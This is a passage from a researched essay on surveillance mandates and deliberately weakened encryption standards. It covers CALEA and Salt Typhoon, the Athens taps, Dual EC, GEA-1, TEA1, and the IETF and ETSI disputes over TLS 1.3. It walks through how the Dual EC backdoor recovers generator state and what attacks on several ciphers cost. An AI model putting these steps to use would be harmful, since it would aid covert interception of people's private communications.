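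A year later, a lawsuit by EPIC, a privacy group, led to the release of a June 2022 report that CISA had commissioned and then kept from the public for four years. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, quotes the report's finding of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. Senator Ron Wyden said that publication in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the intrusions. This is doubtful, because if the campaign ran for two years before its discovery in 2024, the intruders may already have been inside. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange control messages. Former officials told Gallagher that the intruders used it for some early reconnaissance but not to break in, so mandatory patching might have helped more.

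### Whether a mandated interception point can be secured

According to Techdirt's *Wyden*, the FBI's director assured Congress during the 1994 debate over CALEA that the required wiretapping functions posed no security risk. Critics think the two intrusions prove him wrong. Landau calls an interception function in an exchange "an architected security breach". Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who has studied wiretapping systems since the 2000s, told a House committee in April 2025 that something like Salt Typhoon was "inevitable". In the testimony quoted in Schneier's *Arguing Against CALEA* (2025), Blaze argues that the law's requirements have hardly changed in three decades, while the networks have become ordinary computer systems that attackers can enter by ordinary means.

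Landau explains why the risk may have grown. Police can now receive intercepted material over the internet instead of over leased lines, which were easier to protect. Automation has removed most of the people who used to set up taps. Interception orders now sit in central databases. Small carriers often rely on outside companies to handle warrants, so an intruder in one of these companies might reach several carriers. Landau suspects this happened with Salt Typhoon, but she acknowledges that officials have released no technical details, and her link between CALEA and the breach is an inference.

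The opposing view is that carriers can run interception safely and that these carriers ran it badly. The carriers' associations and the FCC majority come close to it by treating Salt Typhoon as a matter of patching, access controls and shared warnings. Much supports this view. The group used known flaws, and T-Mobile, under the same law as its competitors, caught the intrusion early. Carriers would also hold call records for billing and network management if CALEA had never passed, so much of the theft had nothing to do with interception.

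Intruders can steal lists of surveillance targets even where CALEA does not apply, because any company that answers court orders has to keep some record of them. By Landau's account, the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into the phone company PacBell's wiretap databases before the law existed. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that Chinese hackers had reached a Google database of American surveillance targets, although CALEA does not cover information services such as email.

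The Athens case is harder to explain as poor operation. Vodafone's worst mistakes came after the taps were discovered and damaged the investigation. The taps depended on code in Ericsson's interception subsystem that Vodafone had not activated. The intruders were able to write 6,500 lines of code for an obscure type of exchange, so they might have managed without the subsystem, but they would also have had to build the function that copied calls, making more changes for someone to notice. Prevelakis and Spinellis think, however, that Vodafone could have found the taps sooner, for example by looking for calls to the shadow phones that coincided with calls by the same few customers.

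Blaze's proposed remedies fit the Athens intrusion less well than the other. In a passage quoted by Muffett, a security engineer, Blaze calls for continuing security tests and for interception functions to be off by default where no tap is active. The function in Athens was already off, and the intruders switched it on. Others later exploited a suspect random number generator in Juniper's network equipment in much the same way. To keep intruders from switching the function on, an exchange would need to lack the interception code, which is difficult if the law requires every carrier to be ready to tap at short notice.

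Some of the weaknesses came from the standards. J-STD-025A, a version of the American safe-harbour standard, did not require authentication for access to the channels that carry intercepted calls and call data, so a carrier could comply fully and still have an unprotected interface. In 2010 Tom Cross, a researcher at IBM, examined a Cisco design based on ETSI's standards and found that unauthorised people could intercept communications. In 2011 Landau learned that the FCC had never considered testing CALEA-compliant switches for security. That year a former National Security Agency official told her the agency had found problems in every switch it tested.

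Committees can correct faults like these, and the current 3GPP requirements for tamper-evident logs are an improvement. Such logs would have made it harder to hide a tap in Athens, provided the intruders could not stop the system from recording it. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer for this reason.

Nobody knows how often such intrusions happen, because a good interception system hides its taps from almost everyone. The Athens taps were discovered only because the intruders disrupted text messaging, and Landau writes that American intelligence agencies knew of similar intrusions by 2016. The publicly known cases are therefore probably an undercount.

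On this evidence, a well-run carrier can make misuse of its interception system much less likely. But an interception mandate also applies to carriers that are slow to patch, keep logs for only five days, or do not know what their last upgrade installed. The standards body that specifies the function cannot control which carriers run it.

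## Deliberately weakened encryption in published standards

A weakness hidden in an encryption standard lets an outsider read private communications without the knowledge of the people who rely on the standard. Laws and specifications, by contrast, state interception requirements openly, so critics can read them. The best documented case of a hidden weakness is Dual_EC_DRBG ("Dual EC"), a method of generating random numbers that came from the United States National Security Agency (NSA). ISO and IEC, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and NIST, the US government's standards agency, all adopted it. In Europe, ETSI's experts limited the strength of one cipher for mobile data and another for police radio so that manufacturers could export the equipment.

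### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called the key. Designers usually publish the method, so the message stays secret only if nobody can guess the key. A computer makes keys by collecting a small amount of physical randomness and stretching it with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator stores a secret number called its state. For each request for random data, it computes an output from the state, then updates the state using a fixed rule. The rule is public, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

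Some of the generator's outputs are also public. In TLS, the protocol browsers use for secure connections to websites, each side sends the other an unencrypted random number. The same generator may then produce the secret from which the two sides derive their key. An eavesdropper who can work out the generator's state from the public number can compute the key and read the traffic without breaking the cipher.

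### How the Dual EC backdoor works

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, a set of points that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. A computer can find sP quickly even when s has more than 70 digits, but the design depends on nobody being able to recover s from P and sP.

The standard fixes two points on the curve, P and Q. In the main version the state s is a 256-bit number, and the generator uses it twice:

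- The next state is the x-coordinate of sP.
- The output is the x-coordinate of sQ with the first 16 bits removed, which leaves 30 bytes.

P and Q look unrelated, but some number d satisfies P = dQ. Finding d from the two points is impractical. Whoever chose the points, however, could have picked d first and calculated one point from the other. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how an eavesdropper who knows d can use a single block of output:

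1. The eavesdropper tries every value of the 16 missing bits, which gives 65,536 possible x-coordinates for sQ.
2. About half of these match no point on the curve. Each of the others matches two mirror-image points that lead to the same result, so the eavesdropper keeps one of them. About 32,768 candidates remain.
3. The eavesdropper multiplies each candidate by d. For the correct one, d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.
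4. The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state.
5. The eavesdropper computes the next output from each candidate state and compares it with what the target actually sent. Four bytes are enough, since the chance that any wrong candidate matches them is about 1 in 131,000.

The eavesdropper never learns s and doesn't need it. Someone without d can't complete step 3, so the NSA could have let American agencies use the generator without exposing them to eavesdropping by other countries.

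A designer can rule out this trick by deriving Q from a published seed with a public procedure, so that nobody can choose d. The idea was already known. According to *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016), cryptographers in the early 1990s feared hidden weaknesses in the primes used for an American signature standard, and the standard came to suggest "verifiably random" primes with a published seed.

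### How Dual EC got into three standards

By the summer of 2003 an ISO/IEC committee had a draft standard on random number generation that did not include Dual EC, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement based on an unfinished ANSI draft. The replacement included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later published. The committee accepted the American approach, and ISO/IEC 18031 appeared in November 2005, before NIST's version, according to Ashur and Luykx in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*.

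NIST developed SP 800-90 alongside ANSI's document, with nearly the same text. It published a draft in December 2005, allowed six and a half weeks for comments, and issued the final version in June 2006 with four generators, one of them Dual EC. SP 800-90 lists two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, as its authors and does not mention the NSA as the source of Dual EC. Kelsey later said the NSA had provided it. In notes on an internal draft, he wrote that its mathematics was at the limit of his competence and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys".

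In October 2004, Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that July, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. An attacker needs that private key to work out d. Johnson added that Q could instead come from an open procedure, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

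There were other warnings:

- Two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom applied for a patent in January 2005 that described both how to exploit the backdoor and how to avoid it. They apparently did not tell the ANSI committee.
- Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to that committee in 2005, by Kelsey's account.
- Academics in Norway and the Netherlands showed in the spring of 2006 that the output was measurably biased. The obvious repair, removing more bits from each output, would also have closed the backdoor.

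The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted to keep devices that already used them eligible for government certification. It thought other users could reasonably generate their own points. NIST added an appendix explaining how, but advised against it and refused to certify products that used their own points, so companies selling to the federal government could not realistically replace the NSA's.

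In March 2007 NIST revised the algorithm. The 2006 version let software mix extra data into the state before each request, which often broke the link between one output and the next. The revision added another update of the state at the end of each request, which restored the link. The official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler change that would have protected them without helping an attacker.

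### The 2007 warning and the 2013 disclosures

Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They showed that whoever had generated P and Q could predict the generator's future output, but said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. In reply to a critical article by the security writer Bruce Schneier, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone had the "secret numbers", and it kept the algorithm. Most cryptographers lost interest because they assumed nobody would choose a generator so much slower than its alternatives.

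In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which described a $250 million-a-year programme whose aims included influencing standards for commercial encryption. The New York Times wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, a random number generator in a NIST standard, and that the agency had called the effort to win over the international standards committee "a challenge in finesse". NIST's own list showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial software libraries. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, the company's widely used library.

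RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, answered in 2014 that the company's customers were by then mainly the federal government and its suppliers, and that using Dual EC let it meet certification requirements. This is a weak defence, because SP 800-90 contained three faster generators.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave a more innocent explanation the same year, saying that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to pick something so slow, and was happy for others to use different points. This fits the NSA's request about existing devices, but it does not explain the reported payment or why the agency stopped Johnson from discussing an open way to generate Q. Nobody outside the agency has shown that it holds d, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial, though strong.

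### What an attack costs

George also challenged critics to show that the attack worked in practice. Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues had already come as close to this as an outsider can in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014). They replaced P and Q in four TLS libraries with points for which they knew d, then recovered the keys of actual connections using a cluster of 16 processors.

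The computation an attacker needs depends mostly on how much consecutive output the software reveals. TLS normally sends 28 random bytes, two fewer than a full block, so the attacker has to guess 32 missing bits instead of 16. This raises the number of candidates from about 32,768 to about 2.1 billion. The C version of BSAFE revealed a full block, but the attacker had to try 30 possible starting positions for it.

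| Software | Candidates, worst case | Measured time, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | about 1 million | about 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | about 2.1 billion | 64 minutes |
| Windows, using earlier connections | about 2.1 billion | 63 minutes |
| Windows, using a single connection | about 8.6 billion | 183 minutes |

The fourth library, OpenSSL, had passed government certification despite a bug that stopped Dual EC from running at all. After the team fixed the bug, an attack took from about a second to 83 minutes or more, depending on how well the attacker could guess the extra data that OpenSSL mixed in. Checkoway and colleagues estimated that a typical attack on the other libraries used between $0.00001 and $1 of electricity. An eavesdropper could also record traffic and decrypt it years later.

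Dual EC was rare on the public web. A scan of 8 million servers found only 386 with the marker that BSAFE for Java leaves in its connections. Attacking most software that used Dual EC would have taken much less computation if the IETF had adopted "Extended Random", a TLS extension that an NSA employee co-wrote in 2008 at the request of the Defense Department. It lengthened the public random numbers, which would have cut the candidates an attacker had to check from 2.1 billion to 32,768. The proposal gave "cryptographic parity" as its reason, but Bernstein and colleagues found that it did not define the phrase and that no known attack justified the change. The IETF never standardised the extension.

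### The Juniper intrusion

In December 2015 the American equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its firewalls. ScreenOS used Dual EC with Juniper's own value of Q. It was supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator to hide it from eavesdroppers, but a programming error made it skip that step.

In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, and presumably knew the matching d. The intruder could then decrypt traffic that companies and public agencies sent through the firewalls' encrypted connections. The change went unnoticed for about three years. Juniper had avoided the NSA's Q but kept a design that let anyone who could change one number in the code take over the backdoor.

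### NIST's withdrawal and reforms

NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the September 2013 reports and reopened SP 800-90 for comment. It removed the algorithm in 2014, explaining that the document had never described the origin of the default points. Kelsey had asked about their origin ten years earlier.

In July 2014, an outside panel that had reviewed NIST's methods advised it to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST adopted written principles for its cryptographic work, including transparency, openness and balance. It still consults the NSA, as US law requires. For its main new encryption standards, it has relied on open competitions in which designers from any country submit algorithms and other researchers try to break them. It had chosen the widely used cipher AES the same way in 2000.

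Under the principles, reviewers would probably have rejected Dual EC, because they would have had to explain where every number came from and could not have accepted a classified origin. The principles do less to address a lack of expertise inside the agency, which Kelsey's notes suggest was at least half the problem.

### GEA-1 and the export rules

The European cases involve a cruder method. Anyone who knew how ETSI's ciphers worked could exploit their weakness, whereas only someone who holds d can exploit the one in Dual EC.

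GEA-1 encrypted traffic between phones and masts on GPRS, the mobile data service of the early 2000s. ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed the cipher, which had a 64-bit key, in 1998. The design report required it to be generally exportable under the restrictions of the time, and as strong as that condition allowed. The report did not specify how much strength the export rules permitted.

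Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, obtained the secret design from an anonymous source and found that GEA-1 had only 40 bits of strength. The cipher loads its key into three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The first and third together hold 64 bits, but the set-up procedure lets them start in only 2⁴⁰ of the 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about one in 17 million. An attacker with a precomputed table of 44.5 gibibytes and 65 bits of known keystream (the bits that the cipher combines with the message) can test all 2⁴⁰ combinations.

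To test whether the weakness could be an accident, the researchers generated a million random variants of the two registers. None came close to losing 24 bits of strength. Amzaleg and Dinur also presume that the designers deliberately hid the weakness, in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2*.

The 40-bit figure matches a 1998 French decree that relaxed the rules for encryption breakable in 2⁴⁰ trials. This suggests a link, but the exemption covered use and import, not export. ETSI's stated requirement is better evidence that export rules were the cause.

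ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, two years after other researchers had broken it on stage in less than 15 minutes. Its successor, GEA-2, came about a year after GEA-1, when export rules had eased, and has no similar built-in flaw. Beierle and colleagues still broke it with about 2⁴⁵ operations, though their attack needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream, which is hard to get. They reported the attack to ETSI, which decided that phones should drop GEA-2 as well, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021).

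### TEA1 and police radio

Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 120 countries use radios built to ETSI's TETRA standard. Most of the standard is public, but for over two decades ETSI released the ciphers only to approved manufacturers under confidentiality agreements. ETSI reserved the TEA2 cipher for European emergency services and TEA3 for their counterparts elsewhere. TEA1 was for general use, including in pipelines, electricity grids, and some police and military forces outside Europe.

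Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio. They found that TEA1 first compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits, which leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys. An ordinary graphics card tried them all in 52 seconds. An eavesdropper can recognise the right key because TETRA base stations send some control messages several times, and only the right key decrypts every copy to the same text. The attack only requires listening, so the victims cannot detect it.

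ETSI rejected the word "backdoor". In July 2023, ETSI (2023) replied that it had worked with national security agencies on TETRA's security and that export controls determined the encryption's strength. It recommended adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer between the two radios, to make up for the weakness in TEA1. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the responsible ETSI committee, said that a key with a full 80 bits of strength "wouldn't be exportable". He also said that SAGE had included some government members and that the TETRA project learned of the reduction only when SAGE delivered the cipher.

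The dispute over the word "backdoor" depends on whether ETSI concealed the weakness. ETSI argues that export limits were public knowledge, and its spokeswoman told Zero Day that manufacturers knew about the reduction. Bokslag replied, in a comment to Dark Reading, that TEA1 used 80-bit keys like the other ciphers and that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had ever advertised it as weaker. His argument is stronger, because a grid operator who bought a radio with an 80-bit key could not have found out that the effective key length was 32 bits, while manufacturers and some governments knew.

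Murgatroyd also suggested that, 25 years earlier, 32 bits were probably enough. This is hard to accept because in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days, and a 32-bit key has about 17 million times fewer possibilities.

In October 2023 the TETRA committee agreed by full consensus to publish all the ciphers, including three new ones that it had first planned to keep secret on the advice of governments. ETSI (2023) acknowledged that public scrutiny allows people to find flaws before a cipher is in wide use. Cryptographers have also examined an oddity in TEA3, in which one lookup table gives the same result for two different inputs. Gregor Leander, one of the researchers who broke GEA-1, called the table very poorly done but did not think an attacker could exploit it.

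The third finding, from August 2025, undermines ETSI's 2023 advice. The researchers who broke TEA1 examined the end-to-end encryption in a Sepura radio and found that one version cut a 128-bit key to 56 bits. According to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, ETSI replied that the end-to-end encryption is not part of its standard and that a group within The Critical Communications Association, an industry body, had produced it. ETSI and the association had jointly issued the 2023 statement.

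### Simon and Speck

The Dual EC affair also affected the NSA's proposal to standardize Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers in which nobody had found a backdoor. These lightweight ciphers are meant for devices with little computing power, such as sensors and radio tags. The NSA began designing them in 2011 and published them in the summer of 2013, as the first Snowden documents appeared. In the autumn of 2014 the United States proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard that already contained two lightweight ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA.

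The committee that had accepted Dual EC a decade earlier was also responsible for considering the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck, and its delegates now wanted to know why the agency had made each design choice. The NSA had published the ciphers without a security analysis or an explanation of the design, which ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* describes as a breach of mandatory best practice. In 2017, under strong opposition, the agency released a paper presented as a design rationale. Ashur and Luykx, two cryptographers who campaigned against the proposal, replied in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018) that many questions remained open. The NSA also offered to drop all but the strongest versions. In April 2018, after three and a half years of discussion, the national delegations rejected both ciphers.

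The NSA had told the committee that it knew of no technique that it or anyone else could use to exploit the ciphers. It had also certified their largest versions for American national security systems. The certification deserves more weight than it would have had with Dual EC. Only someone with d can use the Dual EC backdoor, so the NSA could have recommended the generator to American agencies without much risk. Anyone who finds a flaw in a cipher's structure can exploit it, which gives the NSA a good reason not to rely on a cipher it knows to be weak.

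Still, the delegates had no way to check the assurance, and an agency that has misled a committee once can't expect the committee to take its word again. Such suspicion, which now also extends to hidden functions in AI chips, is hard to remove because nobody can prove that they don't know a secret. Even if the ciphers were good, users didn't lose very much from the refusal, since PRESENT and CLEFIA were already available. In 2023 NIST chose another lightweight cipher, Ascon, through an open competition.

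Despite the rejection, ISO published two standards, ISO/IEC 29167-21 and 29167-22, in November 2018 for using Simon and Speck in the radio link between tags and readers, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. A different committee, which deals with automatic identification, had prepared them. It almost certainly began before the April vote, since the required ballots and comment periods alone take longer than seven months. So this may not have been a second attempt at a new venue after the refusal. But a company that buys radio tags can now ask for ISO-standard encryption and receive ciphers that ISO's cryptography committee had turned down.

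## Wiretapping requirements refused by one body and accepted by another

The dispute over TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web traffic, was a clearer case of deliberate venue choice than ISO's radio tag standards for Simon and Speck, which may not have been one. The IETF refused to give operators a way to keep decrypting recorded traffic, and the engineer who had proposed it named ETSI as a possible next venue. The IETF had first debated such requests in 1999.

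### The IETF's answer in 2000

In 1999 an IETF working group was writing a standard for how the parts of an internet-based telephone exchange communicate. Some telephone standards bodies had already added interception features, and some participants asked whether this group should do the same. The IETF's leaders first put the question to everyone. In their call for discussion, they asked whether refusing would just leave the work to an industry consortium or another standards body, and whether the IETF could do it more securely, with a reliable audit function.

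Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the subject, and 29 spoke at a general meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, few supported adding the features and many opposed it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained. The leadership published its policy in May 2000 as RFC 2804. (RFCs, short for "Requests for Comments", are the IETF's numbered publications, and only some of them are standards.) The IETF (2000) would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards, for these reasons:

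- National laws differ widely, so a body that covers a single jurisdiction is a better place to meet them.
- Traffic crosses countries with different privacy rules, so users benefit most from connections with as few security loopholes as possible.
- Existing network functions already allow extensive tapping of unencrypted traffic, and no engineering solution allows it when the two ends encrypt properly.
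- Wiretapping features make protocols more complex, which tends to weaken security even when nobody is tapping, and somebody has to protect access to the tap.
- Privacy and commerce on the internet both need strong encryption to be widely available.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is right, because its participants disagreed and because nobody can tell from the traffic whether a particular use of it is moral. But it predicted, four years before the Athens taps began, that people would use effective wiretapping tools illegally as well as legally.

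The third reason has weakened the most since 2000. Police could do a lot with existing functions then because most traffic was unencrypted, but most web traffic is now encrypted. The refusal therefore limits them more now.

### Why the IETF published Cisco's design

RFC 2804 also asked anyone who built a wiretapping mechanism to describe it openly, so that others could look for weaknesses. In October 2004 the equipment maker Cisco did so in RFC 3924. One of its three authors, Fred Baker, had signed the 2000 policy as chair of the IETF.

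The document came through a channel for independent submissions. According to a note at the top, it is not a candidate for any level of internet standard, and the IETF had not reviewed its security. Publishing it was therefore consistent with the policy, although a buyer who saw the RFC number might not have realized that it was not an IETF standard.

*Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) describes a system in which the operator's staff enter an order into a mediation device, which asks a router near the customer to copy the matching packets. Because the router already lies on the packets' normal path, even a technically skilled target who traced the route would notice nothing. If the operator holds encryption keys, it can pass them on. Each tap stops at a set time unless the mediation device renews it, so a failure cannot leave a tap running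 beyond its authorised period.

Publishing the design helped Tom Cross of IBM look for weaknesses in it in 2010.

### Pervasive monitoring as an attack

The IETF discussed mass surveillance at its November 2013 meeting, months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures. That discussion led to RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), which defines pervasive monitoring as surveillance that gathers content or metadata indiscriminately and on a very large scale. It uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. The motive makes no difference, because a protocol cannot block criminals while letting a well-meaning agency do the same thing.

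RFC 2804 only kept wiretapping features out of IETF standards, while RFC 7258 committed the IETF to making monitoring more expensive or infeasible where possible. RFC 7258 also covered random monitoring of a whole population, which did not count as wiretapping under RFC 2804 because that document defined wiretapping as the targeting of particular people.

RFC 7258 is a "Best Current Practice" that records the consensus of the IETF, whereas RFC 2804 was informational. People writing new specifications don't have to add a section on monitoring, but they need a good answer if someone asks how they considered it. RFC 7258 also allows network management and spam filtering, and states that making networks unmanageable is "not an acceptable outcome". The banks' later request depended on the same concern about keeping networks manageable.

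More detailed guidance does not bind authors. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (RFC 6973, 2013) lists questions for them about which identifiers a protocol exposes, who can see them, whether the protocol needs them all, and what control users have. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280, 2017) adds questions on matters such as censorship, anonymity and access for people with disabilities. It came from the IETF's sister organisation for research, the Internet Research Task Force, as did a 2024 update of its guidelines. Both RFCs are informational, so a working group can ignore them, though a reviewer can use their questions to hold up a careless draft.

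### Why a reused key opens every recorded session

Before a TLS connection can carry encrypted data, the client (such as a browser) and the server have to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper may be watching. They do this with a method called Diffie-Hellman. In an example with small numbers, everyone knows 5 and 23.

1. The client picks a private number, 6. It calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8.
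2. The server picks 15 as its private number and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
3. The client raises the server's 19 to the power of 6, and the server raises the client's 8 to the power of 15. Both get a remainder of 2, the shared secret, from which they derive the session's encryption keys.

The eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 but not 6 or 15. With numbers this small, anyone could try every possibility. Real connections use numbers or elliptic curve points so large that working backwards is impractical.

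If the server uses 15 again for the next customer, who picks 13 and sends 21, it raises 21 to the power of 15 and gets a remainder of 7. Anyone who has the number 15 and recordings of both sessions can do the same calculations, getting 2 for the first session and 7 for the second. The same method works for any other recorded session in which the server uses 15, because the recording includes the client's public number. Each side also mixes random values into the keys, but these cross the network unencrypted too.

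With forward secrecy, the server instead picks a new private number for every session and deletes it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in next year finds nothing that would decrypt traffic recorded this year. The server still has one long-lived key, but in TLS 1.3 it uses that key only to prove its identity. Someone who steals it could impersonate the server but couldn't read old traffic.

Earlier versions of TLS also allowed RSA key exchange, in which the client encrypted a secret with the server's long-lived public key. Anyone with a copy of the matching private key could decrypt all the recorded sessions. Many companies had built their monitoring on this, but TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange.

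### The banks' request

In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology arm of an American financial industry association, asked the TLS working group to delay the new version until it had a workable alternative. BITS represented about 100 of the 150 largest American financial companies. These companies decrypted copies of their internal traffic to detect malware, fraud and stolen data, and to trace faults through layers of equipment. American law also required them to keep the communications of brokers and some other staff. Kennedy argued that monitoring software on a broker's own computer is a poor substitute for decryption because the supervised broker controls the computer.

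In July 2017 five engineers proposed a remedy in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017). It changed only the second of the three steps above. The server would send the same public number every time, and the company would give copies of the private number to its monitoring devices. Customers' connections would keep fresh keys as far as the edge of the company's network, and the static key would apply only inside. They listed the weaknesses of other methods, such as the billions of session keys a large company would have to export and manage, and the cost and delay that proxies would add at every point by decrypting and re-encrypting traffic.

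The engineers acknowledged "a deliberate weakening of some security properties" and recommended changing the static key regularly. If a company changed it daily, a thief with one key could read only one day's traffic. But they also required companies to keep old keys to analyse past traffic, so a thief who reached that archive could read all the traffic encrypted with those keys.

Nothing in the design could confine it to a company's internal network, either. A public website could use a static key in the same way, and an ordinary browser would connect without an error or warning.

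At the IETF's meeting in Prague that month, the working group's chairs put up a slide asking whether the group should consider the subject, with the subquestion "Is this wiretapping?" Under RFC 2804 it arguably was not, because the definition requires that none of the recipients know about the third party, and a bank that installs the monitoring device knows. RFC 7258 fits better, because a customer who expects a private connection to the bank has not agreed to a further listener. The chairs asked people to hum for or against working on the subject, and Russ Housley, a former IETF chair who had co-written the proposal as a consultant to the financial industry, reported that the room was evenly split.

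### The London refusal

Critics had objected that the client had no say. Housley and Ralph Droms answered them in March 2018 with *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (2018), under which the client had to opt in. The working group discussed it in London on 19 March. The minutes of the IETF (2018) meeting record several objections:

- Ted Hardie, chair of the Internet Architecture Board, the IETF's advisory committee on design, expected states to require operators to share the keys for later analysis.
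- A client would agree to share its keys without knowing who would receive them.
- Benjamin Kaduk asked why data centre operators needed to change TLS, since they could agree on something among themselves.
- David Schinazi asked what the point was if browsers did not want to implement it.

Kathleen Moriarty, one of the IETF's security directors, asked whether the design could be limited to connections between servers inside a data centre. The proposers declined because some companies have clients outside it, such as payment terminals in shops. This weakened their case, because they had presented the need as internal. The hum produced no consensus to adopt the draft.

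Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had hummed loudly in favour, according to *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* (Ermert, 2018). The centre accepted that TLS 1.3 protected individuals better against mass monitoring, but thought well-designed encryption could harm cybersecurity by limiting what defenders could see. BITS accused the IETF of providing "privacy for crooks". After the hum, Housley said the industry could seek a standard elsewhere, for example at ETSI. The IETF's leadership approved TLS 1.3 the next day.

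### ETSI's variant and its name

ETSI already had a related project, called mcTLS, before London. In July 2017 the IETF's security directors complained about the project, whose purpose, they wrote, was "to enable third-party monitoring" (Moriarty and Rescorla, 2017). They asked ETSI not to use the name TLS because it could mislead users and governments about the protocol's security. ETSI replied in August that it planned to use the name only when referring to IETF standards.

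In October 2018 ETSI's cybersecurity committee published a specification for "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS. ETSI (2018) said that industry needed it to detect attacks and meet legal duties, and that it would keep users from having to return to older, less secure protocols. The mechanism is almost the same as in the 2017 proposal. The main addition is a notice in the server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. The notice contains a fingerprint of the static key and text describing who may hold a copy of the key.

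The notice improves on silent key reuse, but only weakly. Browsers written for ordinary TLS 1.3 can ignore it, and ETSI's *Middlebox Security Protocol; Part 3* (2019) makes it optional for clients to display it or refuse the connection. The specification also has a version with no notice, for cases where the client's operator already knows about the monitoring, for instance from a company's acceptable use policy. According to the specification, the notice's accuracy depends on trusting the server and everyone who holds the key.

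In December 2018 the IETF's security directors, by then Kaduk and Eric Rescorla, reminded ETSI of its assurance about the name and argued that the static key alone made ETSI's version a different protocol (IETF, 2018). *TLS clients reject static DH* (Gillmor, 2018), a draft from the same month, advised clients to refuse connections to servers that used a static key. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote RFC 7258, wrote that ETSI was taking up "cast-off proposals" that had failed at the IETF because they were insecure.

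ETSI renamed eTLS Enterprise Transport Security in March 2019 but kept the static key. According to Boing Boing, ETSI had asked NIST to delay its guidance on TLS 1.3 and recommend eTLS instead. NIST published the guidance in August 2019 and told federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by 2024.

### Deep packet inspection at the ITU

In November 2012, the ITU approved a standard for a broader form of monitoring. Recommendation Y.2770 sets requirements for deep packet inspection, including identifying applications from their traffic.

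Study Group 13 considered the text for approval in June 2012. Germany asked for more time and then objected. It gave its reasons in CEPT's *Position on draft new Recommendation ITU-T Y.2770* (2012), which it wrote to win support from other European telecommunications administrations. The draft described equipment that could discard, redirect, copy or slow down packets, log them, and report abnormal traffic. It recommended that the equipment handle information about users' identities and the applications they used. The examples in its appendices included changing a packet's contents, blocking internet telephony, identifying people who uploaded files with BitTorrent, and detecting a specific file sent by a particular user.

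Germany argued that the ITU should not standardise technology that increases control over the content of communications. It cited the ITU's constitution, which commits members to protect the secrecy of international correspondence, and noted that the techniques came close to lawful interception. The same article lets governments pass correspondence to their authorities under national law, but Germany took this to mean that interception was a national matter.

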